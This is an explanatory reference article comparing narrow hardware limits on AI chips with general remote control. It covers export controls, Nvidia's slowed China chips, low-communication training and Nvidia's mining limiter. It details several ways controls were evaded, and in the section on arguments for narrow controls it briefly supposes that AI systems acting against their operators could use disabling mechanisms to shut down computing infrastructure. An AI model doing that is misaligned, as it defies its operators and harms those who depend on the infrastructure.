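# Narrow hardware mechanisms versus general remote control of AI chips

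## How an AI chip can be controlled after it is sold

An AI chip is a data-centre processor, such as Nvidia's H100, built for training and running AI models. Researchers and governments have proposed adding features to these chips that would let someone other than the owner restrict or check their use after the sale. Some proposals are for narrow mechanisms, which can only enforce one rule set in advance or report whether it is followed. The rule might limit how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. General remote control would instead let an overseer choose, after the sale, which chips to restrict and how. The overseer is whoever has legal or technical authority over the chips at that point. This could be a regulator, the manufacturer or an international body. A narrow mechanism limits how much a corrupt or coerced overseer can misuse it, but also limits what an honest overseer can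 enforce.

Much of the interest in controlling chips after sale grew out of US export controls. In October 2022 the Department of Commerce restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that neither the department nor exporters had a reliable way to find out who held a chip once it had left the country. It describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. In October 2023 the department asked for hardware features that could limit the training of large models, and said that chips that had them might be exempt from the restrictions. Such features are attractive because they stay with the chip whoever owns it, as *Computing Power and the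 Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out.

### How many chips train one model

Training a large model means adjusting its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until its outputs improve. One chip would take far too long, so developers split the work. Some chips run copies of the same weights on different batches of training data, while others hold different pieces of a model too big for one chip's memory. Either way, each chip soon needs results from the others. After each batch, the chips combine the adjustments they computed so that every copy starts the next batch with the same weights. Chips that finish early wait for the slowest one.

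The links that carry data between chips are called the interconnect. The largest developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats fast communication between chips as a key requirement for training at the frontier. An overseer could therefore limit this training by slowing the links. Each chip would still work by itself, but a large group of them would spend most of its time waiting. Slowing the links is less effective against low-communication training, in which groups of chips exchange data only rarely.

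### Firmware, signing keys and attestation

Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip. The manufacturer can usually replace it with an update to fix faults in chips it has already sold. If a chip accepted any update, anyone could take it over, so it first checks where the update came from. The check uses a pair of numbers. The manufacturer keeps one secret, the signing key, and uses it to compute a signature over the update. The other number is public and stored in the chip. The chip uses it to confirm that the signature came from the holder of the signing key and that nobody has altered the update since. The public number cannot be used to make new signatures. Secure boot repeats this check every time the chip starts, so that only signed firmware loads. Apple's iPhones use the same technique.

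Attestation sends signed statements in the other direction, from the chip to an outsider. The factory fuses a unique secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign statements about its identity, software or work. An outsider with the matching public key can verify that a statement came from that chip. The H100 already has fused keys, secure boot and attestation (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). But Nvidia designed these features for clouds where many customers share hardware, and they offer little protection against an owner who physically attacks the chip.

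A rule can therefore be placed in the chip's firmware or in its wiring. Whoever holds the signing key can loosen, tighten or replace a rule that depends on firmware, as Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limiter partly did. Nobody can change a rule in the wiring after manufacture, even to correct a mistake. The signature check also makes more ambitious controls possible. One is an operating licence, a signed, expiring permission without which a chip slows down or stops. Another is a programmable rule-checker, a second processor that would supervise the AI chip and apply whatever rules its overseers had signed.

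### What capture means

Capture occurs when someone who controls, coerces or has broken into the overseer uses its powers for their own ends. An official inside a licensing agency might find a pretext to withhold permissions from the main rival of a friend's AI company. Even if the staff of the company that holds the signing key are honest, their government might threaten to prosecute the company unless it disables the chips of a country with which the government has fallen out. A thief could also copy the key and send orders that the chips would accept as real because the signatures are valid.

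Courts and inspectors can restrain an official who misuses the key that signs orders to the chips, but they can do little about a thief who steals it. They may not help at all if a government coerces the keyholder and also runs the courts. Splitting the key among several holders, so that a quorum must sign before an order takes effect, makes both theft and coercion harder. But Sastry and colleagues see a drawback in requiring every party to approve a large training run, because a rule that stops any one party from acting alone also lets each of them veto technical progress. A narrow mechanism instead removes the order itself from what the chip can carry out, so it matters less who holds the key.

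Governments have built access into chips before. The US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, promoted as a security product, contained a back door that let officials read private data. CNAS cites the Clipper chip as a bad example and Apple's Secure Enclave, which checks firmware on iPhones and MacBooks, as a good one.

### Five questions for every mechanism

The label "narrow" is too loose to compare designs with. Five questions do better:

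1. What can the overseer order after the sale?
2. Can the order single out one owner?
3. Who can change the rule?
4. What happens if the overseer falls silent?
5. Which violations does the mechanism stop, and which does it only reveal?

The commands a chip accepts limit how much control over it can be misused. Commands that can target one owner are easier to misuse, because an official who shuts down every chip in a country also shuts down those of friends. To target one owner, an overseer needs to tell chips apart, which attestation keys make easy, and needs a record of who owns each chip.

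Some designs are broader than they look because someone can change their rules after the sale. CNAS describes a mechanism that allows fast communication only among a certain number of chips, with technical parameters that the exporter can update. When the chips are sold, the mechanism only limits cluster size. Whoever controls the updates could later lower that limit to one chip, and could do so for a single customer if updates can differ between customers.

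An overseer can stop communicating with a chip by choice, or because of bankruptcy, war or a cut cable. A fixed limit on the chip keeps working as before. If the chip depends on an operating licence, the licence expires and the chip slows or stops, just as if the overseer had ordered it. If chips are instead designed to run until they receive a stop order, an owner can avoid the order by taking them off the network.

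A chip that requires a licence will not do the work without one, whereas a location check only produces evidence. In the version CNAS describes, servers in known places send the chip a signal, and the chip's reply shows the farthest it can be from them. Someone must then act on the result, which slows down an honest overseer but gives a court or a colleague the chance to block a dishonest one.

### Counting the possible orders

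Counting the different orders the overseer could give in a fixed period, such as a week, makes the first two questions more exact. The figures are this reference's own calculations, not a published measure.

| Design | Possible orders per period | With ten chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | none | none |
| One switch for all chips | 2 | 2 |
| Separate permission for each of N chips | 2^N | 1,024 |
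| Programmable rule | no fixed bound | no fixed bound |

If each chip has a separate permission, the overseer can allow or block each one individually, which gives 2^N possible combinations for N chips. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, that number has about 30,100 digits. If each permission sets one of k speeds, there are k^N combinations. These formulas don't apply to a programmable rule, because the overseer can write new conditions about what the chips may compute, for whom and when.

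The count of possible orders does not measure how much harm one order can do. The single switch allows only two orders, all on and all off. Separate permissions allow the same two, so the worst blackout is the same under both designs. They also allow 2^N − 2 other patterns, in which some chips run and others do not. A corrupt official wants these patterns because they hurt a rival and spare everyone else. A saboteur who has stolen the key may be satisfied with the single switch. Narrowing from separate permissions to one switch therefore protects well against favouritism but hardly at all against sabotage, and good protection against sabotage requires removing the switch.

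### Arguments for narrow, flexible and no controls

Experts at a 2024 workshop held by RAND, an American research institute, favoured the narrower designs. Their opinion is weak evidence about hardware that mostly does not exist yet, but the reasons for caution had already been published.

Sastry and colleagues discuss both a narrow and a general mechanism. The narrow one restricts fast networking to a pre-authorised set of chips. They call it relatively blunt and worry that a limit meant for frontier training could also slow unrelated work. They have more concerns about remote enforcement by renewable licence, including security, privacy and the abuse of power. They add that criminals, or even AI systems acting against their operators' wishes, could use a disabling mechanism to shut down computing infrastructure. Elsewhere they warn that companies may try to use the state's new authority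 for their own ends, and that centralised power has in the past suppressed dissent and entrenched inequality. They conclude that remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. The warning rests on general history and experience with other technology because the chip mechanisms were what they called "unproven".

The proposed remedy is partly legal. A statute could limit the kinds of control an agency may impose and the information it may demand, and could require judicial review, internal inspectors and public reports. Such a law would also narrow control, but less securely than a hardware limit, because the next government can repeal it and a thief would ignore it.

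O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on a different workshop, held in August 2024 with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, favour mechanisms that policy-makers can adapt as risks change. They argue that researchers cannot foresee every use policy-makers will have for these mechanisms, and that changes to chips take a long time to reach production. CNAS likewise supports updatable limits, because they avoid locking one approach into a whole generation of chips. Sastry and colleagues, despite their warnings, want regulators to review thresholds at least once a year, but regulators could not change a threshold fixed in the hardware. The choice between fixed and flexible mechanisms depends on whether the overseer or the technology is more likely to change for the worse during a chip's lifetime. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge the risk from overseers, warning that careless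 designs could give governments new means of surveillance.

*The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, an early critique by Vipra, rejects all such controls. Its first argument is function creep, the spread of a tool beyond its original purpose. Police forces, for example, have introduced facial recognition to find missing children and ended up using it for mass surveillance. Vipra expects chip controls to spread in the same way to any computing that a government finds inconvenient, including ordinary business under a state that favours certain companies. This objection applies much more strongly to temporary licences, which Vipra takes to be central to the proposals, than to a fixed limit. A fixed limit cannot be expanded on chips that already have it, although a government that has won one concession from manufacturers can ask for a wider one in the next generation.

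Vipra's other objections apply to narrow designs almost as strongly. If the United States imposes controls on everyone's chips, other countries cannot verify that it isn't also making uncontrolled chips for itself or keeping a secret back door. A narrow design does not reassure buyers who doubt that it is narrow. This distrust gives other countries reason to build their own chip industries, and Vipra cites China's progress under export controls as a sign that this has begun.

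### How close the mechanisms are to working

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into four grades of readiness, adapted from the scale engineers use to track a technology from first concept to working system. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as production systems or functional prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones are concepts with no clear way to build them.

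| Mechanism | Rating by Ansari |
|---|---|
| Link-speed limits built into the chip | Speculative |
| Limits on cluster size imposed from outside the chip | Near-term |
| Location checks in software | Near-term |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Workload attestation | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches in the chip that need regular licences | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
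| Separate processor that checks programmable rules | Requires R&D |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

None of these reaches the top grade, and being narrow does not make a mechanism ready to use. The link-speed limit, which is about as narrow as a mechanism can be, has the lowest rating, partly because nobody has published an analysis of which speed would prevent frontier training and still permit legitimate scientific computing. Remote disabling has a split rating because Ansari expects many states to refuse a switch that another country controls, which makes the fear of capture itself an obstacle to adoption.

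The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, without a formal survey of experts. Secret work inside chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further along. Ansari also cites an earlier estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the mechanisms would take another four years to spread widely enough to matter. If engineers fixed a limit at the start of development, it would be five and a half to eight years old by the time most chips carried it.

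## Limits on the speed of links between chips

The United States has used link speed to decide which AI chips companies may sell abroad. From October 2022 to late 2023, companies needed a licence to export fast chips with fast links to China, and Nvidia responded by building chips with slower links. Those chips could not be controlled remotely after they were sold, so they provide a rare real-world test of how a fixed limit holds up when buyers and sellers try to work around it.

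### The 600 GB/s threshold of 2022

The Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for a chip bound for China only if the chip reached both of two limits. The first was the ability to exchange 600 gigabytes (GB) per second with other chips, counting both directions and every connection except those to working memory. The second was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers reaches this score. The bureau presumed that it would refuse licence applications.

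Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia needed to get under only one limit, and it chose to slow the links. The A800 calculates as fast as the A100 but exchanges data at 400 GB/s. The H800 is a version of the newer H100 with links cut from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor* describes a second threshold of 150 GB/s, which both chips still exceeded. But this threshold triggered only the lighter anti-terrorism controls, which apply to countries such as Iran and North Korea, so Nvidia could sell both chips in China.

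The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the faster links, so a slow link that an update could speed up would have counted as fast. Nvidia told Reuters in November 2022 that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit, so a firmware update should not be able to push its links past it. For both tests, the bureau used the highest figure that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

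### Why the bureau dropped link speed in 2023

A year later the bureau removed "interconnect bandwidth" from the tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) attributed the change to public comments, recent technical developments and an analysis of how the first rule had worked. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the new rule itself, was more specific. The bureau had learned that some chips outside the old limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that Nvidia had designed its China chips around the very measure the bureau now dropped. (In one reply to a commenter, the bureau wrote that it was keeping the measure, but the new thresholds contain no link speed.)

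The 2023 rule restricted a data-centre chip, however slow its links, if its score reached 4,800, or if its score reached 1,600 and its performance density reached 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The bureau added this measure so that buyers could not replace one restricted chip with several small ones. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, quoted an official who called such substitutions "chiplet workarounds".

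The A800 and H800 immediately failed the new test. For its next China chip, the H20, Nvidia again reduced what the rule measured and kept the rest, this time lowering the score instead of the link speed. The H20's links run at the full 900 GB/s, but its score is 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of controls could begin.

The 2023 rule could stop further sales but could not affect chips that Chinese companies already owned, so their H800s went on exchanging data at 400 GB/s. An adjustable limit would have let the bureau slow those chips, but it would have given later officials the same power.

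### Fixed Set

In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also asked for hardware features that might earn a chip an exemption. Its example was a product containing up to 256 AI chips, with their ordinary processors and network cards. Data would move at full speed inside the product but could cross its boundary at no more than 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Limiting one direction is enough to slow training across several such products, because each must both send and receive results. A chatbot's replies need far less than 1 GB/s, so the product could still serve a large model to the public.

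Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND took up the request in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), and called this kind of design Fixed Set. Chips in a pre-authorised group exchange data at full speed within the group and slowly with everything else. To enforce this, each chip must recognise the others in its group. In the bureau's sketch, each chip signs messages to its neighbours with a secret key held in a tamper-proof part of the chip. A chip that receives a valid signature from a member of its group can open the fast link. O'Gara and colleagues suggest also encrypting the links, which would help protect a model's weights from theft and could let an outsider verify which chips are working together.

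The bureau also asked how long such products would take to reach the market, what they would cost and whether anyone would buy them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, answered the request with *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security*, which proposes a pilot programme.

How narrow Fixed Set is depends on who decides which chips belong together. If the manufacturer burns the membership list into the chips at the factory, nobody can alter it later, and Fixed Set is as narrow as the H800's slow links. But chips break, and a replacement can't join a group whose list is fixed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. At that rate, a group of 256 would have a fault about every three weeks. A restart fixes some faults, but others require a new chip.

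Owners will therefore want someone who can sign a new list. Whoever holds that signing key can refuse to sign, either for everyone or only for some owners. A cluster of 100,000 chips contains 391 groups of up to 256, so the keyholder makes fewer separate decisions than if each chip needed its own permission. This hardly limits favouritism, since each group would normally have a single owner. If the lists never expire, the keyholder can't shut a group down and can only let it shrink as chips fail. Lists that expire would let the keyholder shut a group down by refusing to renew its list, which would make Fixed Set an operating licence.

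Two other variants also give the overseer more choices. Ansari reports that H100s already count the data passing over their links, and that designers could add logic to enforce a maximum specified by a licence. This would require less new hardware, but the maximum would be adjustable, and owners can reach the counters through firmware because Nvidia built them for debugging. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes fixed sets and slow links, among other methods, to make a chip less useful in restricted regions or for prohibited purposes. A limit that depends on the region needs an up-to-date list of restricted regions, and whoever edits the list can slow chips already in use.

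### What 1 GB/s does to a training run

Suppose a model's weights consist of 70 billion numbers, called parameters. After each batch, every copy of the model has to share one adjustment, called a gradient, for each parameter. At 2 bytes per gradient, each copy's gradients take up 140 GB.

A common way to combine them is to arrange the participants in a ring. Each divides its gradients into pieces and passes them to its neighbour, which adds its own. After one trip round the ring every piece holds a complete sum, and a second trip delivers the sums to everyone. With N participants, each one sends

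2 × (N − 1)/N × 140 GB,

which is close to 280 GB when N is large. At 400 GB/s this takes 0.7 seconds. (The H800's 400 GB/s combines both directions, so sending alone would take 1.4 seconds.) At 1 GB/s it takes 280 seconds.

How much the cap slows training depends on how long the chips calculate between exchanges. Suppose each participant is a Fixed Set of 256 H100s, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word. If the set processes a million tokens per step, the calculation takes 4.1 seconds. With a 280-second exchange after every step, the chips would work about 1.4% of the time, which would make ordinary training across several sets pointless.

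If the sets exchange results only once every 500 steps, the 280-second delay averages 0.56 seconds per step, and the chips work 88% of the time. Sending 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones cuts the average delay to 0.14 seconds per step.

The bureau's wording suggests that the limit applies to the whole set rather than to each chip. If each of the 256 chips could instead send 1 GB/s, the set could send 256 GB/s in total, and even an exchange after every step would take only 1.1 seconds.

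### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and published a technical report on it in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. This reduces calculation but requires more communication, because the chips must send each token to the chips that hold the relevant parameters. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to four servers of eight chips and had the chips transfer data while calculating. They also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15%, for communication. Faster links might have freed some of these units for training.

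Training took 2.79 million chip-hours, and in DeepSeek's own tests V3 performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time. This supports the bureau's view that the H800 was nearly as useful for training as the chip it replaced. But Nvidia had slowed only the links inside each server. Between servers, DeepSeek had a standard network that gave each chip 50 GB/s. For 256 chips that comes to 12,800 GB/s, compared with 1 GB/s for a Fixed Set of the same size. DeepSeek's methods could not have made up for a cap that strict, because V3's chips exchanged data continuously.

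### Low-communication training

The method that could close it is DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *DiLoCo: Distributed Low-Communication Training of Language Models* (2023). Every group of chips starts with the same weights and trains by itself for several hundred steps on its own share of the data. Each group then calculates how far its weights have moved. The groups average these movements, apply the average to the shared starting weights and begin again from the result. Each exchange is as large as in ordinary training, but exchanges happen far less often.

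A model of 150 million parameters, trained with eight groups and one exchange every 500 steps, reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Conventional training on the same amount of data, with exchanges at every step, reached 15.30. The largest model in the paper had 400 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards, and the main experiments started from a model that had already had some conventional training.

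Later work used real long-distance links. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 14 servers across three continents. Connections ran at about 0.06 to 0.5 GB/s, all below the bureau's 1 GB/s, yet the chips were busy 83% to 96% of the time. The groups exchanged results every 100 steps and compressed them to a quarter of the usual size. In 2025 Douillard and colleagues described Streaming DiLoCo, a version that sends the weights in parts while training continues, so chips spend less time waiting.

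Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that it had used Decoupled DiLoCo, a successor to DiLoCo, to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions. The same year, a project called Covenant trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, with about 20 participants connected over the ordinary internet.

| Run | Parameters | Links between groups | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
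| DiLoCo, 2023 | 0.15 billion | Exchange every 500 steps; speed not tested | Slightly better than conventional training |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | About 0.06–0.5 GB/s | No matched comparison |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion | About 0.25–0.6 GB/s | Average test score within half a point of conventional training |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Ordinary internet | No matched comparison; close to Meta's Llama 2 70B of 2023 |

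Slow links can therefore support the training of fairly large models, and the measured losses of quality are small. But INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 chips at a time and Covenant about 160, so either run would have fitted inside a single Fixed Set of 256, where a cap would not have affected it. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Covenant's run took about one-seventh as much computation as V3. O'Gara and colleagues recount that a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a model at 10^26 operations, about 200 times as many as Covenant's run used.

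The same executive order, revoked in January 2025, also required cloud companies to report clusters with more than 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second (12.5 GB/s), as Ansari notes. Sites joined by links as slow as those in the table would not have counted as one cluster, so low-communication training weakens reporting rules as well as caps.

### What a cap still hinders

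A Fixed Set might have slowed a training run the size of DeepSeek's V3 by about a quarter. The run's 2,048 chips would have formed eight sets of 256, and the original DiLoCo experiment also used eight groups. Exchanging 671 billion 2-byte numbers among the eight sets takes about 39 minutes at 1 GB/s. If the sets did this every 500 steps, it would add 4.7 seconds per step to V3's roughly 20. With 4-bit numbers, the slowdown would have been 6%. These estimates assume that DiLoCo works as well for a model of V3's size and design as for much smaller ones, which nobody has shown publicly.

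The largest developers would face a harder problem. A cluster of 100,000 chips would break up into 391 groups, and the published experiments have used a few dozen at most. Quality tends to fall as the number of groups grows, because each group sees less of the data between exchanges and its copy of the model drifts further from the others. *Scaling Laws for DiLoCo* (Charles et al., 2025) found that this penalty shrinks as models get larger, but tested models of no more than 10 billion parameters. A cap may therefore hinder the largest runs most, as its designers intend.

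The limit would also hinder training of models too large to fit in one set. Training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights, the gradients and the records used to adjust the weights. A set of 256 H100s has about 20,000 GB of memory, enough for about 1.3 trillion parameters if no room is left for intermediate results. Newer chips have more memory, so the largest model that fits in a set grows with each generation unless the permitted set shrinks.

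Limits on link speed would have almost no effect on some other work. CNAS (2024) estimates that a cutting-edge general model needs thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips, but treats specialised models separately, such as those for writing code or predicting protein sequences. Models that need no more than 256 chips would train in one set at full speed. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, also tolerates slow links, because most of the chips generate attempts and only occasionally need new weights. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025 with chips scattered around the world.

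A regulator could respond with a lower cap. In the 70-billion-parameter example, if the chips exchange 16-bit numbers every 500 steps, a cap of about 0.14 GB/s would leave them idle half the time. If the owner switches to 4-bit numbers, the cap must fall to about 0.034 GB/s to have the same effect, which is slower than many home internet connections. At that speed, copying a full backup of the training run out of the set would take around eight hours. Each further reduction would also do more harm to unrelated scientific work.

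### Who keeps power under a fixed cap

The answers to the five questions depend mainly on whether anyone can re-form the groups.

| Question | Fixed link speed, or Fixed Set sealed at the factory | Fixed Set that a keyholder can re-form |
|---|---|---|
| What can the overseer order after the sale? | Nothing | Approve or refuse changes to a group |
| Can the order single out one owner? | No | Yes, when a group needs a change |
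| Who can change the rule? | Nobody, if it is in the wiring | Whoever can sign new group lists |
| What if the overseer falls silent? | The limit stays | Groups keep running but can't replace failed chips |
| What does it stop or reveal? | Slows large clusters, reveals nothing | Slows large clusters, and the lists show which chips work together |

Once a chip with a sealed cap on its link speed has been sold, nobody can misuse commands to change the cap, because it accepts none. But before the sale, someone has to set the threshold and decide who may buy chips that exceed it, and both decisions can favour particular companies. For example, a limit of 500 GB/s would bar one manufacturer's 600 GB/s chip and allow a rival's 450 GB/s chip without naming either company.

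The threshold is at least public. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the 2022 rule into force before asking for comments, but it published answers to the 43 it received. Its decisions on individual licences are much harder to check. When a commenter asked for figures on pending, refused and conditional licences, the bureau replied that the law requires it to withhold certain information unless release is in the national interest. This secrecy is meant to protect companies' confidential business information, but it would also make it easier for an official to favour a friend.

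The government can also treat companies differently under a published rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists "party-specific actions" among its ordinary tools. The 2023 rule was due to take effect in mid-November, but Nvidia disclosed that officials had ordered it to comply from 23 October. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to meet the 2023 thresholds. In July the government let sales resume, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue.

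In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% cut of the sales. The H200 scores more than three times the 4,800 limit, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that it is six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip that Chinese companies could legally buy. These decisions show how much a government can change its rules for one company without any hardware control, though none of them proves that anyone captured the bureau.

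A fixed cap could reduce this power. If capped chips were exempt from licensing, as the bureau suggested in 2023, officials would have fewer applications to grant or refuse. The government would still decide who could buy uncapped chips, and these would be worth more to a favoured company if its rivals could buy only capped ones.

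## Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limiter and the power to update firmware

The A800 and H800 had slow links that Nvidia said nobody could speed up. Nvidia has also restricted chips through software that it could replace after the sale. In February 2021, it began using such software to limit cryptocurrency mining on consumer graphics cards, whose chips are closely related to its AI chips. The limit looked narrow because it applied only to mining and did not affect games.

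### The limiter from launch to removal

Until September 2022, the network of the cryptocurrency Ethereum rewarded people, called miners, for carrying out huge numbers of repetitive calculations. Graphics cards do these well, and miners bought so many that gamers struggled to find any. In response, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the driver for the new RTX 3060, the program through which a computer operates the card, would look for specific attributes of Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about half. Nvidia offered miners a separate line of cards without display outputs.

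The limiter therefore also helped Nvidia sell different products to different customers. O'Gara and colleagues see a similar commercial use for controls on AI hardware. Some customers train AI models on large numbers of connected gaming cards, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service, and the company could use such controls to stop them.

PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* reports Nvidia's first claim, that "the software cannot be hacked to remove the limiter", and its more careful second one, that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the firmware and the chip stopped users from removing the limit. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* was sceptical from the start because a single altered driver could remove the limit from every card. A source quoted in The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't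 crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* thought only someone with Nvidia's private signing key could bypass the limiter.

Nvidia then lifted much of the limit by accident. Less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, the company gave developers and Windows testers driver version 470.05, which lacked part of the limiter. The cards accepted the driver because its signature was genuine (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). Nvidia withdrew it, but copies were already circulating and the driver had no expiry date. The damage was limited because industrial miners preferred Linux, on which this driver did not run, and because some of the limiter's other checks still worked.

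In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. It exempted cards people had already bought, according to Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. A limit on those cards would have been hard to enforce, since their owners could have kept using older drivers without it.

The limiter had failed on at least some cards by 7 May 2022, when the mining company NiceHash announced that its software could fully unlock them, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Ethereum's network stopped using miners on 15 September. About a month later, a new Nvidia driver lifted the limit altogether. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports a test in which that driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti's mining speed from 75 million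 to 103 million calculations per second.

Judged by the five questions, the limiter was broader than its single purpose suggests. Only Nvidia was supposed to be able to change the rule, which it could do with any new driver. The limiter applied to whole product lines, but a driver can read a card's identification number, so Nvidia could have written one that treated a particular owner's cards differently. If Nvidia had gone bankrupt, the cards would have kept the limit. The limiter was designed to slow mining and had no intended role in reporting who was mining.

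### Why a rule about one workload errs and ages

A cap on link speed works the same way whatever the data are used for. The mining limiter, however, had to detect mining before slowing it, and its detection was imperfect. It slowed Ethereum Classic, a much smaller currency than Ethereum with a nearly identical algorithm, while miners of some other currencies, such as Conflux, could work at full speed.

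Ethereum mining was also easy to target because every miner had to run the same published algorithm, or the network would reject the result, and that algorithm strains a card's memory in a distinctive way. AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle* reports no sign that the RTX 3060's limiter had slowed anything else.

AI training would be harder to recognise than mining. Training a model, using it to answer questions and much scientific computing all consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Developers can also change a model's design or number format. A rule written to catch today's training would probably miss some later methods and slow some harmless work. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) describes firmware for operating licences and expects it to be simpler to build than the mining limiter because it doesn't have to distinguish between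 kinds of work. Workload attestation would leave outsiders to judge what kind of work a chip was doing.

The limiter lost its main target less than 19 months after launch, when Ethereum stopped using mining. If Nvidia had etched the rule into the chip, those cards would still mine Ethereum Classic at reduced speed today. Because the rule was in software, Nvidia could remove it once it was outdated, but one mistaken release could also undo it.

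### Where a designer can put a rule

A limit is most permanent when it is built into the chip's wiring. For example, a chip can have slow links because it has fewer connections. Read-only memory is about as permanent, but it holds program code, often including the code for the first step of secure boot.

One-time fuses allow a few irreversible changes after manufacture, because a chip can blow a fuse but never restore it. The designer chooses whether blowing a fuse tightens or lifts a limit. If it tightens the limit, a corrupt overseer could restrict a rival's chips, and an honest successor could not undo the damage. If it lifts the limit, the overseer can't restrict anyone further, but could still free a friend's chips and leave everyone else's capped. The factory can also disable the circuit that blows the fuses, which makes the setting permanent. Otherwise, the firmware usually controls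 that circuit, so whoever signs the firmware controls the fuses.

Signed firmware is the most flexible choice. But the signatures on old versions remain valid, so an owner could avoid a new rule by reinstalling an earlier version. Rollback protection prevents this by storing on the chip the lowest version number it will accept, which can only go up. Nvidia's documentation for the H100 lists this feature.

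Rollback protection blocks a flawed release only after the chip's minimum permitted version has been raised above it. Until then, as Petrie points out, the owner can keep exploiting that release indefinitely. Similar protection for drivers might have let Nvidia block version 470.05, but only on cards whose owners installed a newer driver, which miners had no reason to do.

| Where the rule is | Who can tighten or replace it later | Who can remove it later | What happens if it has a security flaw |
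|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Nobody | Nobody | The flaw lasts as long as the chip |
| Read-only memory | Nobody | Nobody | The flaw lasts as long as the chip, and a flaw in the boot code can defeat every signature check |
| One-time fuses | Whoever can blow the remaining fuses, if blowing them tightens the rule | Whoever can blow the remaining fuses, if blowing them lifts the rule | A spare fuse may disable the faulty part; otherwise the flaw stays |
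| Signed firmware | Holder of the signing key | Holder of the signing key, or an owner who reinstalls an older version | An update fixes it, but owners can go back to the flawed version |
| Signed firmware with rollback protection | Holder of the signing key | Holder of the signing key | An update fixes it permanently on chips that install it and raise their minimum version |

A mistake in permanent code can be serious because the manufacturer cannot correct it in devices already sold. In 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw in the read-only boot code of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in Nintendo's Switch games console. The flaw let owners run software that Nintendo had not signed. Nintendo could not repair the more than 14 million consoles it had already sold and could only correct new ones at the factory.

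If an AI chip had a similar flaw, the overseer could no longer enforce any rule that depends on the signature check, and the owner would lose protection against an intruder who installs altered firmware and copies a model's weights. Replacing a cluster of 100,000 flawed H100s, at around $30,000 each, would cost about $3 billion.

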